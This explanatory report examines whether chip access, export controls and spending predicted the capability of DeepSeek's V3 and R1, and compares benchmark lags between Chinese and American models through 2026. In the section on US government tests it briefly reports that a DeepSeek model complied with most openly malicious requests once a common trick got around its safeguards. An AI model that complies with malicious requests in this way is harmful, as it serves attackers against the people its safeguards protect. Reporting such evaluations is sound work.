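# DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as a test of judging AI capability from chips and spending

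## What did chip access and spending lead analysts to expect of Chinese AI?

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are large language models, computer programs that answer questions and write text and code. DeepSeek, an AI company in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, trained to write out a long chain of steps before it answers. Both models came close to the best American models of the time, and DeepSeek said the computing for V3's training cost about $5.6 million, a small sum in an industry that spends billions on chips. A week after R1's release, DeepSeek's app led the download chart of Apple's American store, and American technology shares fell. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in early 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington,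 places DeepSeek's gains in efficiency on a trend that researchers already knew about. Much of the surprise was that a Chinese laboratory was at the front of that trend.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and American companies were also spending more on AI than Chinese ones. Many people in and around the US government thought Chinese developers were some years behind and cited their limited access to chips as a reason.

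### From chips to models

Input indicators measure what goes into AI development, such as chips, spending or staff. Output indicators measure what comes out, such as scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) or the tasks that a model completes. Input indicators are practical because some are available before a model is built, when it has no benchmark scores yet. For example, Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips, publishes its sales by region every quarter.

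A badly chosen indicator can make an AI system look stronger or weaker than it is. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023), a Foreign Affairs article by Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, researchers on Chinese AI, gives the example of WuDao 2.0, a model the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released in 2021. *Forbes* admired it largely because it had ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-3, the forerunner of OpenAI's ChatGPT. But extra parameters help little without more data and computing power to match, and WuDao 2.0 combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count.

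Training compute is the input indicator with the closest tie to a model's capability. It is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training the model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, for instance a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. Developers often report GPU-hours instead, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip (a GPU, or graphics processing unit) running for one hour. To convert GPU-hours into FLOP an analyst needs the chip's peak speed and the utilisation, which is the share of that peak that the training run achieves:

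training compute in FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation, performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. A thousand such chips running for thirty days use 720,000 GPU-hours and perform about 10^24 FLOP. If chips rent for $2 per GPU-hour, that run costs $1.44 million.

The reasoning that led from US policy to an expectation about Chinese models has three steps:

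1. Export controls reduce the number and quality of the chips that Chinese developers can use.
2. With fewer or slower chips, those developers train their models with less compute.
3. With less training compute, they produce weaker models than American developers do at the same date.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security advisor, stated the core of the argument from chips in October 2024, when he told the National Defense University that developing advanced AI systems "requires large volumes of advanced chips", according to Boston Global Forum's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024). The argument from spending differs only in its first step, which is that a developer with less money buys or rents fewer chips.

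Each step can fail separately. Analysts can undercount a developer's chips, because sales controls don't affect chips it already owns, chip models that fall just outside the rule, or chips it rents abroad. A country's total is also a poor guide to its best laboratory, because a developer with fewer chips can run them for longer, raise their utilisation or give one model a larger share of them. And less compute produces a weaker model only if the developer's methods are no better than its competitors'. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, differs between companies and rises over time.

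The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how long a chip shortage should delay a developer. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute, that computing resources grow 4.6-fold a year and that better algorithms add a further 3-fold, for a combined 13.8-fold. If these rates hold, a Chinese developer with methods as good as the leader's but a tenth of the compute would reach a given level of capability ten or eleven months after the leader (ln 10 ÷ ln 13.8 = 0.88 years). With a quarter of the compute, the delay would be about six months. A two-year delay would require a 190-fold gap in compute (13.8 squared). This calculation is crude, and CSIS calls an extrapolation from the same rates "highly oversimplified". Still, people who put China two or three years behind must have assumed either an enormous gap in compute or some handicap besides chips.

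### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

Fortune (2022) reported that Nvidia disclosed at the end of August 2022 that it could no longer sell its A100 chip, or the forthcoming H100, to customers in China. Converge Digest's *U.S. blocks shipments of NVIDIA’s A100 and H100 to China, Russia* (2022) said the restriction also covered any later Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and interconnect speed. Interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with neighbouring chips, and it matters because a large training run spreads one model over thousands of chips.

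The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security then issued a general rule on 7 October 2022. Its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), describes limits on advanced chips, supercomputers and the machines China could use to make such chips itself. The rule still tested chips on both arithmetic speed and interconnect speed, so a chip that was fast at arithmetic remained legal to export if its interconnect was slow enough.

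Nvidia used that gap quickly. Government sources told CSIS that officials had expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and had assumed Nvidia would need several years to design a new product for China. They did not know that Nvidia could alter finished chips. Its chips contain tiny electrical fuses that let the company switch off defective parts. Nvidia blew some of these fuses in the A100 to lower its interconnect speed without reducing its processing power, and sold the result as the A800. The H800, a version of the H100 for China, took minor re-engineering. Both were good enough that Chinese buyers had little reason to smuggle the originals. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China from the end of October 2022 to the end of October 2023 came to more than $9 billion, though that figure includes chips that few people use for AI.

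Former officials interviewed by CSIS said the administration knew by December 2022 that the rule was not working as intended. The Bureau of Industry and Security revised it on 17 October 2023. The new rule dropped interconnect speed as a criterion and controlled any chip that exceeded either the old limit on processing power or a new limit on performance density, which is processing power relative to chip size (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). Export Compliance Daily reported that, according to officials, the density limit would cover the A800 and the H800. The rule also covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but the bureau only asked for public comments on chips that Chinese companies rent over the internet. Nvidia responded with another chip for China, the H20, which has far less arithmetic speed than the H800 but plenty of fast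 memory, so it is better suited to running finished models than to training new ones.

Training compute is a count of arithmetic, and the 2022 rule still allowed the sale to China of chips whose arithmetic speed was close to the best in the world. An analyst who assumed that Chinese developers lost access to good chips in October 2022 was a year too early, and the chips they bought during that year still worked after the second rule took effect. DeepSeek later reported that it had trained V3 on H800s.

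### A hedge fund with ten thousand chips

DeepSeek's own chip supply began even earlier. Its parent, High-Flyer, is a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded in 2015 and that uses machine learning to trade. Liang started DeepSeek in 2023, with High-Flyer's money and computers, to pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the full range of human abilities. The two businesses need some of the same skills. High-frequency trading funds compete to save tiny fractions of a second, so they hire engineers who can make a data centre run as fast as possible, and American AI laboratories told CSIS that they also recruit from such firms.

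Liang told a Chinese interviewer in 2023 that High-Flyer had gone from one GPU to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. By mid-2022, according to a *Financial Times* report that CSIS cites, it had more than 10,000 A100s and had spent over 1.2 billion yuan (about $180 million) on two data centres. Only four other companies in China had as many A100s, and all four were large technology firms. High-Flyer had made these purchases before the first restriction. Anyone who judged China's AI capacity by looking only at its internet companies would have missed one of the country's five largest holders of the A100, then the best chip on the market.

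### Late, never, or not at scale

Before 2025, some people claimed that China might never reach a given level of AI capability, others that it might get there some years after the United States, and others that it might build strong models but fail to spread them through its economy. A new model does not test these claims equally. The dated statements by prominent people are mostly about delay.

In June 2023, Toner, Xiao and Ding argued in Foreign Affairs against a common warning in Washington that regulating AI would hand the lead to China. They concluded that China trailed by "years, not months". Chinese researchers had told them that the country's language models were "at least two or three years" behind American ones. Chips were one of several reasons they gave. Of the Chinese models they had studied, 17 ran on Nvidia chips and only three on Chinese ones, and Huawei appeared to have trained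 one of those three, PanGu-α, with far less computing power than is considered good practice. They gave as much space to Chinese developers' habit of reworking foreign research, and compared China to a slower cyclist in the leaders' slipstream. They gave similar space to censorship and to draft rules that would have made developers vouch for the truth of their training data.

A cyclist in a slipstream depends on the riders in front but may be only a wheel's length behind them. Similarly, a Chinese model that matched an American one within months by building on published American work would contradict the claim of a lag of "years, not months", but not the claim of dependence. The article also includes a reservation, that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner".

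Ding also estimated the gap from model performance, without using any input indicator. In an interview with Asterisk, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, he compared the release date of GPT-3 with the dates when Chinese laboratories produced models that did as well on benchmarks, and found a gap of one and a half to two years. That is somewhat shorter than the Chinese researchers' impression, and it describes models from before the export controls.

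Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, spoke often about China's lag in AI, and his explanation shifted toward chips between 2023 and 2024. At Harvard in October 2023, he said that China had come late to the field, and he blamed a lack of training data in Chinese and unfamiliarity with open source (The Harvard Crimson, 2023). Harvard Gazette (2023) reports that he also cited the loss of the best chips, and that he put China "a couple years behind" but predicted that it would win in the end. In *Eric Schmidt on buying TikTok*, Barinka, Hyde and Alba (2024) quote him as saying on 7 May 2024 that the United States was two or three years ahead, "which in my world is an eternity", and that a shortage of semiconductors was holding China back.

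Two weeks later, Schmidt explained the mechanism to Gardels in *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, an interview for *Noema* magazine. He said China was about two years behind and was not investing comparable billions, for reasons he did not fully understand. He argued that a developer can train a large model on slower chips by using more of them, so the controls amount to "a cost tax" that would make China's progress harder and slower but would not stop it. This prediction is more exact than a number of years because it implies that a Chinese model should cost more to train than an American model of the same quality. A Chinese model that matched an American one but cost less to train would be direct evidence against it, provided that both costs covered the same things.

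Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, gave a similar figure in a speech on 2 December 2023. Breaking Defense's *‘Game on’* (2023) reports her saying that the United States was "a couple of years ahead of China" and would deny China its most advanced technology to keep it from catching up. She offered no basis for the estimate. Martin (2023) takes his headline, *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*, from a blunter sentence in the same speech.

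Each of these people described China's lag at the time, so their statements are forecasts only if we assume the lag stays the same. On that assumption, we can calculate when a Chinese model should have matched the best American model available when each person spoke.

| Date | Statement | Lag | A Chinese equal to that day's best American model should come |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding in Foreign Affairs | at least two or three years | between mid-2025 and mid-2026, or later |
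| October 2023 | Schmidt in Harvard Gazette | a couple of years | around October 2025 |
| 2 December 2023 | Raimondo in Breaking Defense | a couple of years | around December 2025 |
| 7 May 2024 | Schmidt in Barinka and colleagues | two or three years | between May 2026 and May 2027 |
| 21 May 2024 | Schmidt in Gardels | about two years | around May 2026 |

A Chinese model that arrived well before the date in its row would be evidence against the forecast, but not necessarily against the description, because China may have been two years behind in the summer of 2023 and then caught up.

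Toner, Xiao and Ding got their view of the lag from researchers in China, and Schmidt got his from visits there, where nearly all the work he saw began with open Western models. None of them calculated the lag from a count of chips. They cited the chip shortage afterwards, to explain the lag and as a reason to think it would last. An early Chinese success would therefore show that people had relied on the shortage to maintain a gap without working out how large a gap it could maintain, rather than that they had miscalculated capability from chips.

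Claims that China could never reach the American level are much harder to find. In a later interview about his new book, Schmidt described Chinese rivals to the best American models as something he "never thought would be possible" (CEOInterviews, *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, a rough transcript), but in May 2024 he had told Gardels the opposite. When Raimondo said "No way are we gonna let them catch up", she was stating what the government meant to do rather than claiming that China was incapable of it.

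The official case for the controls also made no prediction that a single Chinese model could refute. In September 2022, three weeks before the first general rule, Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, gave up the older policy of staying a couple of generations ahead and called for "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. That policy would be failing if China's chip industry closed the distance, but a good Chinese language model trained on American chips has little bearing on it. The legal text of the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), does connect chips with models. It states that China wanted advanced chips to develop and deploy AI models that would help it surpass American military power. This explains what the models are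 for, but the rule does not estimate how far behind the controls would keep China.

By the end of 2024 Raimondo herself expected less of export controls. She called them "speed bumps" in a *Wall Street Journal* interview published four days before DeepSeek released V3, and Asia Times quotes her as saying that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand". She thought the way to beat China was to innovate faster. The term "speed bumps" implies a delay of unstated length, so almost no result could count against it.

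Ding raised most of the doubts about deployment. In testimony for the Senate's intelligence committee in September 2023, Ding (2023) distinguished a country's capacity to innovate from its capacity for diffusion, which means getting a technology into general use. He argued that measures of diffusion can predict long-run growth better, because the path from an invention to higher productivity is long and uncertain. In an essay for China Leadership Monitor, he applied this argument to AI and criticised an earlier report by Schmidt and the political scientist Graham Allison for concentrating on China's strength in research. Rapid adoption of AI by ordinary Chinese businesses would be evidence against his argument, but benchmarks don't measure adoption, so V3 and R1 do little to test it.

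### Schmidt changes his mind

Schmidt reversed his view before V3 existed. On 18 November 2024 he told an audience at Harvard that the United States was falling behind. According to The Harvard Crimson (2024), he said that he and other experts had known that software leaks, but had thought that the United States could hold back China's hardware, "and it worked for a while". He added that the Chinese "appear to have been able to assemble enough chips to pull it off".

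Schmidt still assumed that capability depended on compute, so when the models were better than he expected, he concluded that China must have had more chips than he had thought. His view of spending also changed. In May he had said that Chinese investment was below the American level, but in November he said that the Chinese government "over-invest in key areas" in a way that America does not. Neither account contains a figure for Chinese spending.

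Schmidt gave a different explanation in PBS's *Are We Ready for the AI Revolution?* (2024), an interview broadcast on 13 December. On a visit to China a year and a half earlier, he had been convinced that the country was two years behind, but "unfortunately, I was wrong", since Chinese models had come very close to the American ones "even with all of the chip restrictions". On this account, the shortage was real and the Chinese succeeded despite it. The November explanation calls for a better count of chips, while the December one calls for a lower estimate of how much a chip shortage can hold back AI development. Schmidt did not choose between them. He had changed his mind because of the models Chinese companies had produced. He named Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, in the transcribed interview, and DeepSeek on American television in the same week as the PBS broadcast.

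### Those who had rated DeepSeek highly

Others had noticed DeepSeek months earlier from publicly available material. In May 2024 the company released V2, the predecessor of V3, as an open-weight model, which meant anyone could download its parameters and run it. The accompanying paper described a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a small part of the parameters for each piece of text, and a new method for shrinking the data a model holds in memory while it writes. DeepSeek charged about 1 yuan (14 US cents) per million input tokens, which are words or parts of words. That month the research firm SemiAnalysis drew attention to the design and the price, and judged that DeepSeek was doing original work and not merely copying Western companies. On 20 November 2024 DeepSeek opened a preview of R1 to the public. Later that month the newsletter ChinaTalk published a translated interview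 with Liang under a headline that called DeepSeek the quiet giant leading China's AI race.

A low price is ambiguous evidence, because it can mean either that a model is cheap to run or that a rich owner is selling below cost. The paper and the downloadable parameters are better evidence, because other engineers can check whether the design saves as much memory and arithmetic as DeepSeek reported. The preview of R1 let people see directly what the company could do, though only through DeepSeek's own website. None of this evidence showed how many chips DeepSeek had.

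In its 2017 AI strategy, which CSIS quotes, the Chinese government aimed for "major breakthroughs in basic theories" by 2025 and for some Chinese technologies to reach a world-leading level. Governments announce many such targets, so an analyst in 2024 had no strong reason to treat this one as a forecast.

The favourable view of DeepSeek would also have looked mistaken if V2's successor had fallen far short of American models on outsiders' tests, or if DeepSeek's low prices had turned out to be subsidised. The view was less specific than it may seem in hindsight, because a reader of the V2 paper could think DeepSeek was the best laboratory in China and still believe, as Schmidt did in May 2024, that the best Chinese laboratory was two years behind.

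## How close to the best American models were V3 and R1?

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 did about as well as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. R1 did about as well as o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, between one and four months after OpenAI released it. Some outside measures show longer gaps, up to about ten months for V3. All of these gaps are far shorter than the two or three years that Schmidt and others described in 2023 and 2024.

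### V3 against GPT-4o, Claude and Llama

DeepSeek compared V3 with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, all American models. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's paper on R1, repeats all the scores except Llama's. Each figure is the percentage of questions or tasks the model got right.

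| Benchmark | What it tests | V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | general knowledge, multiple choice | 88.5 | 87.2 | 88.3 | 88.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | a harder version of MMLU | 75.9 | 72.6 | 78.0 | 73.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 | 51.1 |
| SimpleQA | obscure facts | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 | 17.1 |
| MATH-500 | competition mathematics | 90.2 | 74.6 | 78.3 | 73.8 |
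| AIME 2024 | a hard high-school mathematics contest | 39.2 | 9.3 | 16.0 | 23.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing real software | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 | 24.5 |
| Aider-Polyglot | editing code in several languages | 49.6 | 16.0 | 45.3 | 5.8 |

V3 beat GPT-4o on every test listed here except the one on obscure facts, and V3 and Claude each won half of the tests against the other. In mathematics, V3 was at least eleven points ahead of all three American models. DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on worked solutions from an internal version of R1, which probably accounts for some of that lead. Claude beat V3 by nine points at repairing real software, the listed task most like a programmer's job.

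Outside measures differ on how close V3 was to the best American models. SemiAnalysis rescaled four benchmarks so that the best result of the period on each counted as 100, then averaged them. GPT-4o scored 95.5 and V3 scored 94.1. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm. On that index, the first proprietary model to reach V3's level was Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released 9.8 months before V3.

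By December 2024, though, GPT-4o was no longer the best American model at hard problems. The full o1 scored 79% on AIME, twice V3's score, and 76% on GPQA Diamond against V3's 59%. V3 had caught up with American models that answer directly just as OpenAI was moving on to models that reason before answering. DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, 25 days after V3.

### R1 against o1

DeepSeek's paper gives scores for both R1 and o1 in eleven rows:

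| Benchmark | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| DROP (questions about a passage of text) | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA | 30.1 | 47.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (recent programming problems) | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces (programming contests), percentile | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| Codeforces, rating | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 53.3 | 61.7 |
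| AIME 2024 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | 97.3 | 96.4 |

o1 is ahead in six rows and R1 in five. Epoch AI remarked in January 2025 that this was about as close as a result could be. Codeforces fills two of the rows, so by benchmark the score is five all.

Where R1 beat o1, the margins were small. Its lead on AIME was less than a fifth of one problem in a thirty-problem contest, and its lead on SWE-bench Verified was one or two tasks out of 500. R1's largest lead on any benchmark was 2.5 points, while o1's largest leads were 17 points on obscure facts, eight on code editing and four on science. R1 had therefore matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming but was weaker on factual knowledge and some practical coding.

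Guo and colleagues used OpenAI's published scores for o1 because the model was hard to access from mainland China. Differences in how two companies run a test can easily change scores by more than the smaller margins in the table. They also tried to keep test questions out of R1's training data by deleting any text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a question or its solution. This filter misses paraphrases, and they concede that R1 may have seen versions of questions from benchmarks released before 2024. Epoch AI expected o1 to be somewhat better overall than the table suggests, since developers tend to publish flattering results for their own models, but thought o1 and R1 were comparable for most uses.

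Neither reasoning model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet at repairing software. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because each attempt takes a long time to check. R1 also could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator.

R1 also did well with ordinary users. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, it tied for first place with o1 and an experimental Google model on 24 January 2025, when scores were adjusted for the style of the answers. R1 had received only four days of votes by then. Such votes are also a poor measure of ability on very hard tasks, since several models can answer an everyday question well.

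### One month or four?

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full version on 5 December. R1 came out 130 days after the preview and 46 days after the full version, so its capability lag depends on which version it equalled.

DeepSeek's table suggests that R1 matched the full version, while *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) suggests that it matched the preview. Raschka used a second scale from Artificial Analysis, the Progress Index, which makes models from different years comparable. For each open-weight model, he found the first publicly available proprietary model that scored at least as high. For R1, that was the preview, which OpenAI had released 130 days earlier. Four months is the safer estimate of the gap because it doesn't depend on scores that two competing companies measured separately.

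R1 had not caught up with OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 came out, and released a smaller version, o3-mini, eleven days after R1. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, o3-mini scores 141.6 and the revised R1 that DeepSeek released in May 2025 scores 142.2, so DeepSeek reached o3-mini's level four months after o3-mini's release.

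Even the least favourable of these figures is inconsistent with a constant lag of two years. When Schmidt gave Gardels the two-year figure in May 2024, GPT-4o was a week old, and seven months later DeepSeek released V3, which was about as good. Even if V3 was only as good as Claude 3 Opus, the lag was under ten months.

### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with Anthropic's Opus 4 and three OpenAI models, including GPT-5, on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models were R1, its May revision and the newer V3.1. NIST announced the results on 30 September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost all the benchmarks, and solved over 20% more tasks in software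 engineering and cybersecurity. In CAISI's security tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, concluded that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That may be fair for September 2025, but it doesn't show how DeepSeek compared in January. OpenAI released GPT-5 more than six months after R1, and a difference in the number of tasks solved doesn't measure a lag in time.

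CAISI did estimate a lag when it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. It borrowed a statistical model from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who took different questions. Each AI model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

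A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of successes and failures, then rescales the abilities so that a 200-point increase triples the odds of success.

On this scale, CAISI scored V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, at 1260, each with a margin of error of 28 points. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 12.5 times V4 Pro's (3 to the power 2.3). GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and 58% of the time on one that V4 Pro solves one time in ten.

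V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek itself chose, V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

### Is the eight-month figure fair?

Most of the gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 comes from three of the nine benchmarks for which CAISI lists results. V4 Pro solved 32% of a set of hacking challenges, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46% against 79% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a software tool in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. On the other six benchmarks, in science, mathematics and software repair, V4 Pro was never more than seven points behind.

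CAISI's eight-month estimate also depends on giving five fields equal weight, so the one hacking benchmark counts as much as the three in mathematics combined. The statistical model assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. If DeepSeek is a few months behind in mathematics and a year behind in hacking, the estimate mixes the two gaps and is inaccurate for both fields.

There are also reasons to question CAISI's choice of tests. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that CAISI used are private, so outsiders cannot repeat those tests. CAISI belongs to the department that writes the chip export rules, and Lutnick presented its first results as proof of American dominance. The choice of comparison models can also affect the results. In 2025 CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In 2026 it compared V4 Pro's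 cost with that of only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, and V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks.

CAISI answers some of these objections well. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, gave all models the same budgets and supporting software, and ran V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, which makes a faulty set-up unlikely. Developers also cannot train on the questions in a private test. But committing to the benchmarks early only rules out picking them to suit the results, and doesn't justify counting hacking and abstract puzzles as two-fifths of a model's capability.

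*How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong forum post analysing 17 benchmarks, gives the best support for CAISI. It finds that open-weight models are eight to ten months behind closed ones on private benchmarks but only four to six months behind on public ones, so CAISI's result is not limited to the tests it built. Developers may be training their models towards the public benchmarks, on purpose or by accident, or the private benchmarks may happen to test skills that open-weight models lack. V4 Pro's software engineering results fit the first explanation better, since it was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on the public benchmark and 34 behind on the private one. But the private benchmark involves rewriting a whole tool, which is a longer job than repairing a fault, so the second explanation may account for part of the difference.

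On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, V4 Pro was only 2.2 months behind, the smallest gap *How far behind is open-source AI?* had recorded. Whether the gap is two months or eight matters a great deal to any argument about chips. If compute and methods together improve 13.8-fold a year, as in the estimates CSIS cites, a developer with equally good methods would be two months behind with about two-thirds of the leader's compute, and eight months behind with about a sixth.

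### The lag from 2025 to the end of 2026

Most estimates of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons give similar answers because the best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese, and Chinese companies' closed models have not been clearly better than the open ones. In spring 2026, for example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1.

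On that index, the average lag has been short and fairly steady. Epoch AI put it at three months in October 2025 and at four months for January to May 2026. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also finds that the gap between the two countries has not changed much, though it quotes the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (Z.ai) as saying that it might be widening. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets about 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans.

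The lag is longer in cybersecurity. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models, depending on whether the task was a narrow exercise or a long attack on a simulated network. Earlier open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but still well short of the strongest American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. Outside cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in understanding photographs of furniture assembly.

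| Date | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | R1 on the Progress Index (Raschka) | 130 days |
| October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index, average (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| May 2026 | V4 Pro in five fields (CAISI) | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index, average (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | length of tasks completed (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
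| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 in cybersecurity (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index (Raschka) | 93 days |

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model at the start of December 2026. It scored 337 on the Progress Index, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached about three months earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had looked even closer to the leading closed models at its launch. The programmer Simon Willison noted that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, ahead of Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58.

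The lags in the table differ partly because of the tasks used, as with V4 Pro, and partly because of the day on which the analyst measures the lag. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. A month later it was 93, because no better open-weight model had appeared. A lag measured on a model's release day, such as the 130 days for R1, is therefore the low point of a cycle, and an average over several months will be higher.

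The LessWrong analysis finds that the gap between open and closed models was at its smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025. Raschka's figures don't quite agree, putting Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind at its release in July 2024. But Nathan Lambert wrote in his newsletter Interconnects in July 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3 would bring open models closer to the frontier than at any time since R1. He attributed R1's position to DeepSeek switching to reasoning models faster than many American companies. A new method gives a fast follower a chance to catch up that it may not get again the next year. In Chatbot Arena votes, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz, open and closed models stayed about even for nearly a year after R1, until new American models pulled ahead in 2026.

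### Models that nobody outside has tested

All these lags are measured from the day an American company released a model. The company had the model before that, and outsiders seldom know for how long. Raschka gives the same warning about his own figures.

The delay is partly visible with o3, which OpenAI announced on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. o3 scores 147.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. One of Alibaba's Qwen3 models came within 1.5 points of that in July 2025, and Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026. The lag is a little over three months if an analyst counts from o3's release and accepts a near tie, but thirteen months if they count from the announcement and require a higher score. The 1.5-point difference is much smaller than the margin of error in either score.

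A public lag is therefore a lower bound on the time between the first American model with some capability, released or not, and the first publicly available Chinese model with it. The gap between the laboratories could be shorter than the public lag, because Chinese companies hold models back too. For example, DeepSeek used an internal version of R1 to produce training data for V3, which it released almost a month before R1.

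## How much compute did V3 and R1 take, and can the figures be checked?

DeepSeek reported 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3's final training run and a further 147,000 for turning V3's base model into R1. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed, the total cost was about $5.9 million. Outsiders can check the V3 figure fairly well because DeepSeek published the model's parameters and many details of the run, and calculations from these support the figure. R1's figure is harder to check. Epoch AI's estimate from January 2025 was more than three times too high, and even that degree of accuracy was partly due to luck.

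### What DeepSeek reported for V3

The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides the training into three stages. In pre-training, the model learned to predict text. In context extension, it learned to handle texts of up to about 128,000 tokens instead of 4,000. Post-training turned the model into an assistant that answers questions.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
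|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek calculated the dollar figures by multiplying its GPU-hours by an assumed rental price, so they don't record what it paid. At $3 an hour, the same run would have cost $8.4 million. The $5.576 million total covers the final training run, and DeepSeek did not present it as the cost of developing V3. In its report, DeepSeek states that the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a model to measure how much that part contributes.

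### Counting the operations

A standard rule gives a model's training compute from its size and the amount of text it learned from:

training compute in FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

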